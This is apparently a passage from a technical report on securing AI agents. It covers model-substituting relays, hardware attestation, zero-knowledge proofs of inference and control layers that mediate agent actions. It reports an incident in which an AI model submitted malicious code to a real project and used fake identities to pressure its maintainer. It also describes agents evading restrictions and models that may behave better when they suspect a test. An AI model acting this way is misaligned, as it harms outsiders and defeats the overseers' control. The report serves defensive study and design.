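In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through each relay and five times through the official service, and flagged relays whose accuracy differed significantly.

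The researchers flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service. These results don't establish that cheap relays are worse in general, because the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07) and the researchers didn't pick the relays at random.

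The flags don't identify the model behind any relay. Changed instructions can also lower accuracy. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the team dropped an instruction to refuse questions it couldn't answer. A relay that isn't flagged may still be substituting another model. When the researchers replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna, their method flagged only 4% of the simulated relays, compared with 78% when they replaced half.

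The team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of relay and model, and seven pairs changed verdict. Five were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. Some of these had been close to the threshold, and because nobody retested the official services against themselves, it isn't clear how many verdicts would change by chance. But one relay that had matched official accuracy on Astra in the first round was 25 percentage points below it in the second. For the same questions, it returned some correct answers and some that denied recent events had happened. That would fit a relay sending part of its traffic to an older model.

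Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 and a relay's was 4,416. A long hidden system prompt would explain the extra tokens and might also explain poor answers, but a relay could also have simply inflated its count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that relay had charged for the extra tokens.

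In the first round, four relays also returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off, a finding that bears more directly on a control layer. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls. The second round produced none, and neither did the official services. The calls did no harm because the tool was a dummy and the researchers didn't run any of them. They couldn't tell whether the relays had added the calls or a model further along had ignored the setting.

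They also checked 3,332 replies to harmless coding requests for malicious packages, commands and links, and confirmed none. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary requests. But the tests didn't include long conversations, valuable passwords or agents that really run their tools, so the result is little evidence against a relay that attacks only when one of these is present.

### Checking the action whatever its origin

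A relay can also alter a genuine reply on its way to the agent. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many client-side checks assume the agent receives what the provider produced, and an altered reply breaks that assumption.

Identity tests can't justify that assumption. A relay could use the right model for every request, pass every audit, and still change the account number in a single payment. An audit also assesses a batch of past replies, while the control layer has to decide whether to accept the next one. The model name that comes with a reply doesn't help either, since whoever runs the endpoint can write any name.

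The control layer should therefore treat a tool call as an untrusted proposal, even when it appears to come from a model the company has tested thoroughly. If the application has switched tools off, the layer has to refuse any call that comes back, as Wu and colleagues recommend, because the outside system may ignore that setting. If a policy let one trusted model pay small invoices without review, anyone able to put that model's name on a reply could do the same.

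Audits still help a company decide which supplier to keep, and if an audit flags a problem, the company has good reason to require more approvals while it investigates. Audits matter most for permitted actions that no rule checks closely, because there the company depends on the model being as competent as the one it tested. To confirm that the tested model produced a particular reply, the company would need evidence tied to that reply, such as a hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof of the model's computation.

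## Attestations and proofs supplied by the provider

A model provider could attach evidence to each reply without publishing its model. The main options differ in who can check the evidence and what the checker still has to trust:

| Evidence | What the provider supplies | Who can check it | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | A signature covering the request and the reply | Anyone with the signer's public key | The signer's honesty |
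| Hardware attestation | A report, signed by the chip, of which software is running | Anyone who knows which software to expect | The chip maker, its firmware and the machine's physical protection |
| Re-execution | A short fingerprint of the model's internal values | Someone with the weights, the full input and the random seed | Whoever holds the weights, if that isn't the customer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that a particular committed model produced the reply | Anyone with the provider's published commitment | The cryptography and the checking software |

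### Signed receipts

*AEX* (2026) proposes that existing model services add a signed receipt to their ordinary replies, with commitments to the request and the output. A commitment is a short value that fixes some data, so that any later change can be detected. If an intermediary legitimately alters the request or the reply, it adds its own receipt, and the customer gets a chain of signatures from the original output to the delivered one. A relay then couldn't change the account number in a payment undetected.

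Signing a receipt takes little time. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, measured about 0.11 milliseconds to sign a comparable record and 0.14 to verify it. The weakness is that the provider writes the receipt, and the provider, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A provider that secretly runs a smaller model can sign a receipt naming the larger one, and the signature will be valid. The receipt may still be useful in a dispute, because the provider can't easily deny having signed it.

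### Hardware attestation

Attestation moves the signature from the provider to the chip. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operating system and administrators. As Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, explain, the manufacturer builds a signing key into the chip, and the chip signs a measurement of the software loaded into the TEE. In a typical exchange:

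1. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
2. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement, and a public key that the protected software has just created.
3. The customer checks the chip's signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.
4. The customer encrypts the request with the new key. Only the protected software can read it, and that software signs the reply.

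A measurement is useful only if the customer knows which software and weights it identifies. Customers of a closed model can't inspect either, so someone they trust would have to examine both and publish the matching measurement.

Hardware protection reduces performance modestly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models on protected Intel processors. Throughput fell by less than 10%, and delays grew by less than 20%. On NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with its own protection, throughput fell by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Spreading a model over two Intel processors raised the overhead to between 12% and 24% under one form of protection. Song cites another H100 measurement that found a loss of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.

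Many GPUs have no such protection. In that case, a protected processor can check the GPU's work. Suppose the GPU multiplies two large matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. The processor picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong *C* will probably fail it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapted this kind of check to the floating-point arithmetic of language models. With 6,000-token prompts, its system began answering 3.1 to 5.2 times sooner than one that ran everything on the protected processor.

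### When the suspect owns the machine

In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks carried out by attaching a device to a server's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both mainly to the way current chips encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix. Breckenridge and colleagues note that such physical attacks have extracted attestation keys. Someone with one of these keys can sign a convincing report about software that never ran in a protected environment.

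The chip makers don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025) that they are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigation, and that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research.

That exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries about other tenants. It is a serious gap when the suspect is the provider or relay, which may own the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that an attestation report shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so a dishonest operator could keep the server somewhere it can open the case. The paper proposes pairing the chip's report with a second one signed by the cloud provider that houses the machine. Intel likewise advises customers to understand how the platforms they trust are physically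 protected. Both approaches rely on whoever guards the building, so they don't help when the suspect is a model provider that runs its own data centre.

Physically securing the servers doesn't stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root attestation key from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors with software alone. AMD had tied the attestation keys to firmware versions to prevent a machine from passing off old firmware as new. Customers can refuse reports from the affected chips, but only if they know about the flaw.

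### Attested gateways

Attestation can also cover the relay between the customer and the model provider, which Wang and Tian call a gateway. They cite a study of 428 commodity relays that found malicious code inserted into tool calls, access to planted credentials, and one transfer out of a researcher's wallet.

In their design, the software that reads requests and contacts providers runs inside a TEE. The rest of the gateway handles accounts and quotas and sees only encrypted content. Attesting this software isn't enough, because it chooses a provider for each request and the available choices keep changing. The customer therefore sends a contract with the request:

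*C* = (*R*₀, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*)

*R* is the set of permitted routes, each with a provider, a model name, an account and a network address. *R*₀ contains the routes that the gateway may try first. *F* lists the failures that justify switching routes, *k* limits the number of attempts, and *h* fixes the price list. The gateway's operator has a policy in the same form, and the protected software does only what both policies allow.

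Suppose the contract requires the gateway to start with route A and allows route B only if A times out:

| What the gateway did | Does the customer's software accept it? |
|---|---|
| A succeeded | Yes |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Yes |
| B succeeded without an attempt at A | No |
| A failed in some other way, then B succeeded | No |
| A timed out, then B's model answered from a different address | No |

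When the reply is complete, the protected software signs a record of the attempts, usage, charge and a hash of the reply. The customer's software hashes the text it received and compares the two hashes. An application can display text as it arrives, but Wang and Tian advise delaying any irreversible action until this check succeeds. A control layer should therefore hold a tool call until the gateway's record has arrived and passed the check.

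Wang and Tian tested the protected path on a single computer without a TEE. It added 0.44 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile delay when requests came one at a time, and its peak throughput was 79% of an ordinary gateway's. Their version for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted route. The model took about 1.3 seconds to start answering, so a user wouldn't notice the extra delay.

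The design leaves the provider outside the trust boundary. The record can establish that the gateway sent the request to the right address under the right model name, but not which model the provider then ran. The usage figures behind the charge also come from the provider. To cover the provider, the customer would need evidence from inside the provider's systems.

### Running the model again

A verifier that has the weights can repeat the computation, and Song describes several methods for doing so. With TOPLOC, the provider supplies a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the prompt and the reply through its own copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small numerical differences between GPUs. The verifier can process the whole text in parallel, whereas the provider had to generate the reply one token at a time. With DiFR,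 the provider and verifier can instead use the same random seed. DiFR distinguished 4-bit versions of a model from the original almost perfectly.

The verifier also needs the complete input, including any hidden system prompt, and usually the random seed. Customers of a closed model have none of these. The provider could give them to an outside auditor, but customers would have to trust the auditor, and the provider would have to trust it with the weights. Verde spreads the work over several parties, at least one of whom must be honest. Verde also needs software that gives identical results on different machines, and this software slowed calculations on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

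*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reduces the verifier's work. The provider commits to all the internal values of a computation and then reveals those along a path through the network. In a comparison with zkLLM, an earlier proof system, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying took 12.4 milliseconds. But the provider also has to reveal the weights along the path, and the method depends on an assumption about how models behave, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

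### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private data. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then proves that the committed model produced each reply from the customer's request. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider, an auditor or a chip maker.

Producing these proofs takes a great deal of computation. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. FlashProve, a 2026 library, can handle a 400-billion-parameter model. Song puts its proving time per GPU at roughly 71 to 93 times a deployment's prefill time, the time eight H100s take to process the prompt.

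*Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 25 seconds. But the proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so a provider could not rely on them to keep its weights secret.

A second problem is that even an honest provider may be unable to prove the reply it sent. Full proofs such as FlashProve's cover a version of the model that uses integers, whereas providers serve models in floating-point arithmetic. Small rounding differences can build up over a long reply until the two versions produce different words.

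### FlashProve-Next

Song released FlashProve-Next in November 2026 for commercial services that want to keep their normal floating-point software. The provider first publishes a value called `model_id`, which commits it to:

- the weights, in the number format it really uses;
- the hidden system prompts and templates;
- the rule for choosing each token, including a secret key that supplies the randomness;
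- the rounding error allowed in each operation;
- a table of how much each step of the computation costs.

A one-time proof establishes that the committed weights and tables are well formed. For each reply, the procedure is then:

1. The serving software answers as usual and records intermediate values.
2. The provider commits to this record.
3. A hash of the request, the reply and the commitments selects pieces of the computation at random. In another version, the customer supplies a random seed after the provider has committed.
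4. The provider proves in zero knowledge that each selected piece is correct, within the allowed rounding error, given its recorded inputs.
5. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

A valid proof means the provider holds a record of a computation that fits `model_id` and produced this reply. In that record, less than a fraction σ of the work, weighted by the compute it takes, is wrong, and less than a fraction ρ of the tokens break the rule for choosing them. Both limits are one half by default.

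Soundness is the chance of accepting a reply that violates these limits. If at least σ of the work is wrong, *k* random checks all miss it with probability at most (1 − σ)ᵏ. A cheating provider can keep making new commitments until it gets a lucky selection, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. With 105 checks, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most

2⁶⁴ × (1 − 0.5)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

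Other sources of error bring the limit to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The system makes 315 checks, 105 each on the processing of the input, the generation of the reply and the choice of tokens.

There is no guarantee below the thresholds, so a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song chose the default thresholds with common ways of saving money in mind. Switching to a cheaper model makes all of a reply's computation wrong. In Song's tests, lower-precision weights made about two thirds of it wrong before the system counted the effects on later steps. Lowering both thresholds to 10% would take 2,073 checks and 6.6 times the proving work.

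Even 10% is too loose for a payment, because changing an account number takes only a few tokens. The proof covers the exact text of the reply, so it would expose a relay that changed the number afterwards. It might not expose a provider that changed the number while generating the reply, and Song says FlashProve-Next does not protect against small changes of this kind. A provider could also design a cheat to evade the checks. Song estimates that one such method could skip about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, though nobody has measured how much it would harm the replies.

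Proving takes far longer than answering:

| Test | Time to answer | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first prover, 315 checks | 3.84 s | 3,878 s | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, later prover, 153 checks | 5.54 s | 570 s | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, later prover, 6 checks | Not reported | 273 s | 7.2 s |

The first prover took about 1,009 times as long as generating the answer, and the later one took about 103 times as long. The later test used a larger GPU and a weaker guarantee, about one in a million over 2³⁰ attempts, so the improvement doesn't come from the prover alone. The tested models have only 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Song has not produced a full proof for a larger one. Recording the intermediate values slowed the service by 1% to 13%.

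In a test with 12 checks per proof, the verifier accepted the honest reply and rejected all 13 attacks, including altered weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. Song used Lean to check much of the soundness argument. The Lean proofs don't yet cover the security of the underlying commitment scheme, or the link between the argument and the code that builds each proof. There is also no full proof that the later prover keeps the provider's data secret.

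Because proofs take so much computation, Song suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only a random 1%. That would deter a provider from switching models on a large scale, but a control layer would rarely have a proof for the action it is deciding on. Even if it did, a proof that took ten minutes would suit a large bank transfer better than a routine file edit.

A proof ties a reply to a `model_id`, not to a brand name or a standard of quality. To benefit, a company would have to test the model behind a particular `model_id` itself and repeat the tests whenever the provider publishes a new `model_id`. It would then have much stronger evidence of which model produced a reply than statistical tests can give. The commitment would also include the hidden prompts that confuse some of those tests.

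### Correct computations with harmful results

An agent using exactly the model its owner tested could read an email containing hidden instructions and propose a payment to the attacker. An attestation or proof would confirm that the genuine model produced this tool call from this input. It would also confirm the model's output if the model misread an invoice and proposed the $1,000 ledger entry.

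Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) also note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted software can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. FlashProve-Next likewise doesn't guarantee that what outside tools return is true.

Breckenridge and colleagues give an example of how a valid attestation can still support a wrong conclusion. In their system, a model inside a TEE reads a person's purchase history and certifies their expertise, such as in home espresso equipment. Someone who wants the certificate can buy some equipment to get it. When they tested a similar certificate on real Amazon transactions, a modest budget was enough to change the model's score noticeably.

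Tool providers could attest their software too. This would help with tools whose descriptions don't match their code, as long as someone trustworthy had reviewed the code behind the measurement. Showing that a tool had the intended effect would still require evidence from the system where the effect occurs. If GitHub's official MCP server ran in a TEE, a customer could confirm that it was running the published code, but that code could still merge an unreviewed commit.

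## Whether safety requires mediating every action

Attestations and proofs can show a customer what a provider ran, but they don't stop an action. For that, the customer depends on the control layer. The case for sending everything through the layer goes as follows:

1. An agent can do harm only through external actions.
2. The control layer can stop any harmful action it receives.
3. The layer can't stop an action that takes another route.
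4. An agent is therefore safe only if all its external actions pass through the layer.

The conclusion holds even if the layer is bad at stopping harm. If it missed half of all harmful actions, a route around it would still leave the customer worse protected. But mediating every action isn't enough for safety when tools are black boxes, because the layer can't always stop the harmful actions it sees. The $1,000 ledger entry could pass every ordinary check, and the authorization twins in GitHub's merge tool left the layer without a safe choice.

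### Harm without an external action

An agent can do harm just by answering its user. Suppose it reports that a company owes a supplier $1,000 when the invoice is for $1,200, and an accountant pays $1,000. The payment never goes through the agent's control layer. Counting every answer as an external action would preserve the premise that agents do harm only through external actions, but the layer would then have to check whether each answer was true.

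Inaction can be harmful too. If an agent fails to renew an insurance policy, the layer has nothing to block.

Harm also arises when different organisations' agents interact. Two retailers' pricing agents, for example, might each make only permitted changes and still push prices up together. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may govern all of them, several may agree on rules for a shared environment, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single company holds fewer of the necessary controls when the agents share less governance.

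These cases limit what mediation can achieve, but they don't justify leaving a dangerous route open. Let *R* be the set of routes by which an agent's actions can reach the world. A guarantee against a particular harm from those actions requires that

∀*r* ∈ *R*: CanHarm(*r*) ⇒ Closed(*r*) ∨ Checked(*r*)

A guarantee against a particular harm holds only if every route that could cause the harm is closed or checked. Otherwise, the agent might use an unchecked route. This requirement is weaker than mediating every action through a central layer, because routes that can't cause the harm may stay open and checks may happen outside that layer. For example, a purchasing system that refuses unapproved orders meets the requirement for orders placed through it, whatever software submits them.

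*R* also includes routes that nobody meant to provide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration in another company's test environment had given the models internet access, although, according to Anthropic, the models' instructions described a simulation without it.

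### Reducing risk without a guarantee

A company may accept less than a guarantee. Suppose an agent would attempt 100 harmful actions, 90 through tool calls and 10 through shell commands. A layer that blocks every harmful tool call but ignores the shell would prevent 90 of them, provided that the agent gives up when refused. If the agent successfully retries half of the blocked actions through the shell, the layer prevents only 45.

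The value of partial mediation depends on why the agent attempts the harmful action. An agent that makes a random mistake probably won't repeat it by another route, but if the agent is pursuing a difficult goal or following an attacker's instructions, it may well look for another way to do it.

### The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A company might also leave a route open because it trusts the model not to misuse it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took a similar risk in July 2026 when it gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed to download tools, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. AISI had also switched off the providers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so the models differed from the versions available to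 the public.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

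Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, were affected. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated environment, and they had little need to, because AISI had given them internet access. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. A control layer that allowed downloads but refused submissions to outside sites would probably have blocked the malicious code.

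The exercise partly explains the behaviour. Some runs had faulty instructions that implied there was no legitimate solution, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI has since begun adding finer network controls and live monitoring. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

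Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They replayed the worst run in a simulation from just before the code submission. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces added. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A control layer therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether its next action is acceptable.

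### Newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
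| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. If better training explains this, an unchecked route poses less risk to a company. But the newer models also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might behave differently in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from each cause. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

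The rates also depend heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for the earlier model. Anthropic and AISI measured different things, and both found a large improvement. Still, a company planning for a 0.3% rate would take very different precautions from one planning for 30%.

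GPT-5.5's result of zero is weak evidence of restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason they wrote down was a practical obstacle rather than the harm. A more capable model might get past the obstacle. The GPT-6 Astra result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Even if 0.3% were the true rate for scenarios like these, a company could still expect about three attempts in 1,000 such runs, compared with 600 from Mythos 5. Three may be too many if the open route leads to a payment system.

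### Who runs a hosted agent's tools

Checking every route is hardest when the provider runs both the agent and its tools. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) starts from the premise that every tool runs on a particular machine with particular permissions. Client-side tools run in the customer's software, and server-side tools run on the service's own machines.

The customer's chance to stop an action depends on who runs the tool and who runs the agent's loop of planning, acting and observing:

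| Who runs the loop | Who runs the tool | Where the customer can stop an action |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer | Before the tool runs |
| Customer | Provider | Before sending the request that enables the tool |
| Provider | Customer | When the call reaches the customer's software |
| Provider | Provider | Before starting the agent, or at the customer's own systems if the action reaches them |

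According to the providers' documentation, OpenAI's function calling fits the first row of the table, and Anthropic's server tools fit the second. Amazon's AgentCore gateway can apply a policy to tool calls, but the customer depends on Amazon's software to enforce it.

Where a tool runs can also change what a call does. Zhang and Jiang sent the same tool calls through six routes. On routes that didn't pass along the session's context, the system couldn't undo file edits, and a terminal opened in the wrong folder. A customer who checked only the wording of the calls would have missed the difference.

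Moving the loop to a server can improve control for the server's owner. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, consider a company whose departments or clients share one agent service. If each client's software runs the loop, a compromised client can skip the access checks. They therefore put the loop, the tools and the policy checks on a central server, which makes local tool calls slower and gives clients less flexibility. Their security argument assumes that nobody has compromised the server and that its operators are honest. If an outside provider owns the server, the customer can't verify either assumption.

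*External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026) proposes a strict test for external controls. An action may start only after approval from an authority outside the "trust domain" of the system that carries it out. If the authority refuses or doesn't answer, the action must not happen. The system must also have no way to approve its own actions or bypass the check. B. calls any control that fails this test a "surrogate boundary", no matter how well the provider signs its records.

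By that standard, a provider that runs the agent, the tools and the policy check offers its customer only a surrogate boundary. B. accepts that such a boundary may still reduce risk. The document is an expired draft by one independent researcher. It explains the case for external enforcement clearly but reports no tests or other evidence of how well such enforcement works.

### What the customer still holds

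The customer of a hosted agent can still decide which credentials to grant, which data to send and what its own systems will accept. Suppose a company gives a hosted purchasing agent an account that can only create draft orders in the company's purchasing system. The system sends an order to the supplier only after a manager approves it. The company can't observe the agent's planning or its use of server tools, but it can enforce both limits in the purchasing system.

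This arrangement fails if the agent has another way to buy. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a caller with its own supplier credentials can bypass mediation, so the company must not give the agent a login for the supplier's website. A shared account with broad access is risky too. Arceo and Narsing note that agents call tools with their own credentials rather than the user's. A junior employee could then ask the agent for a file that only a director may read, and the agent's account might allow it.

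The company has to control its data before the agent receives it. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything in its input, so their system filters documents first. For a query *q* from user *u*, it retrieves only the documents in

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ ∧ *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

Here *D* is the whole collection, θ is the minimum relevance, and *P* is the access policy. An ordinary search applies only the relevance condition, and such searches exposed another client's data in 98% to 100% of Arceo and Narsing's probes. Adding the permission check eliminated these leaks. A company that doesn't want the provider to have certain documents must run the check itself, because a check on the provider's servers would run after the provider already had them.

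These measures protect only the company's own systems and the data it withholds. A hosted agent could still put a confidential figure into a web search or send an email through the provider's mail tool, and the company might never find out. To prevent that, the company would have to keep the figure from the agent or leave those tools switched off.

### Controllability of the model and the system together

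Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that AI safety requires controllability, and that training and external safeguards each give only partial control. They define controllability as a system's ability to obey explicit commands to stop, change course or respect a limit, and to work normally when there are none. In a controllable system, commands would take priority over the task and interrupt it in time. Limits would bind the agent while it works and persist across many steps, and people could audit the decisions.

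Li, Feng and Sun built ControlBench, a benchmark of 900 tasks that each combine a risky goal with a restriction or other control condition. An agent using GPT-5.2 and the OpenClaw framework continued towards the forbidden goal in 63% of tasks. Adding safety skills reduced this only to 58% with one set of skills and 59% with another. In tasks about gathering information on internal systems, the rate was at least 90% with or without either set of skills. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal another way, which makes partial mediation less effective.

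ControlBench is weaker evidence about a separate control layer. Li and colleagues class the skills as external safeguards, but both sets of skills are additions to the agent's framework, and neither appears to be a gate that alone can carry out actions. The benchmark also counts an agent as failing if it keeps planning or gives usable advice, even when nothing reaches the outside world, so a control layer could block the resulting action without changing the score.

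The two positions are compatible, since Li and colleagues also want a runtime control layer to mediate tool calls. They don't claim to have a complete solution. They mainly add the requirement that the agent respond properly to a command. A control layer can block an order to a new supplier, but if the agent has already cancelled the order with the old supplier, the company also needs the agent to stop and report the problem.

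### Several layers instead of one boundary

Another approach is to combine several safeguards rather than depend on a single boundary. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* recommends four layers of protection and argues that enforcement should extend beyond the gateway. Anthropic took a similar approach after the AISI incident. According to eWeek, Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed, and it tightened containment and monitoring.

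The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each independently miss one harmful action in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But one error can defeat two layers at once. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. In a separate incident at Anthropic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, similar reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from flagging the model's behaviour. A network rule that blocks a connection regardless of the model's reasons doesn't have this weakness.

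A company that layers several imperfect controls still has to identify the dangerous routes and make sure each one passes through at least one layer. For example, three checks on tool calls provide no protection against a shell command that bypasses all of them.

### Supplier contracts and supervision

A customer that can't check a provider's actions can still negotiate contract terms. These might require notice of changes to a model, records of server-tool use, access for auditors or compensation for losses. Such terms don't block a harmful action as it happens, but they give the provider a reason to prevent harm inside systems that no control layer on the customer's side can reach.

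Much of a contract's force comes from the customer's ability to leave. Waghmare and Sufi cite an analysis by the European Central Bank's banking supervisors, which used data from the end of 2023 and found that 82% of externally outsourced critical functions were difficult or impossible to substitute. The figure covers outsourcing in general, not AI agents, and combines the difficult and impossible cases, but it suggests that many banks would struggle to carry out a threat to change suppliers.

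Regulators can impose requirements that a single customer couldn't negotiate. Waghmare and Sufi list rules and guidance on third-party risk from the European Union, Australia, Singapore and international financial bodies. They also cite European regulators' count of 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, 29% of which stemmed from failures at third parties. These figures show why regulators pay attention to suppliers, but they don't show whether the rules prevent incidents.

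Companies can strengthen their position by testing a replacement before they need one. Waghmare and Sufi's control layer, OPCP, accepts a record of such a test if the process, data rules and authority policy are unchanged, the replacement meets the contract, and every test case gives the expected result. However, OPCP also accepted records with no test cases, because a condition on every case is automatically true when there are none. Such a record gives a supervisor no evidence that anyone tried the replacement.

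Contracts may also leave out the people an agent harms. The maintainer in AISI's incident had no part in the exercise and had not agreed to its terms. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agent systems and found that only one included a clear way to challenge an agent's action.

### What full mediation costs

Sending every action through one layer concentrates trust in that layer. If the layer holds all the credentials, an attacker who takes it over can use them all, and a mistake in its policy can affect every agent. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge that centralizing their service hurts availability and privacy and concentrates authority. If the layer blocks actions whenever it can't reach a decision, as B. requires, an outage stops all the agents' external work. Putting checks at each target system limits the damage from one failure, but the company then has more policies to keep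 consistent.

Mediation usually adds little delay. In Zhang and Jiang's service, forwarding a request through the central server added 0.84 milliseconds to a 4-kilobyte read and 12.19 milliseconds to a 256-kilobyte write.

Mediation can seriously disrupt ordinary work. AgentBouncer's strictest setting stopped every attack, but also most ordinary tasks. Strict rules may even undermine mediation, because an employee who can't finish a job through the control layer might give the agent a personal login that bypasses it.

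Software can check every action without asking a person to approve each one, so checking every action need not cause approval fatigue. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent, although they didn't measure these effects. They recommend focusing human attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain situations, and actions that affect people other than the user. Only 6 of the 63 documents in their audit clearly showed where a system placed its checkpoints.

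For the purchasing agent, software could decide whether to allow the agent's price lookups and draft orders, and a manager could review each final order together with the invoice or request that prompted it.
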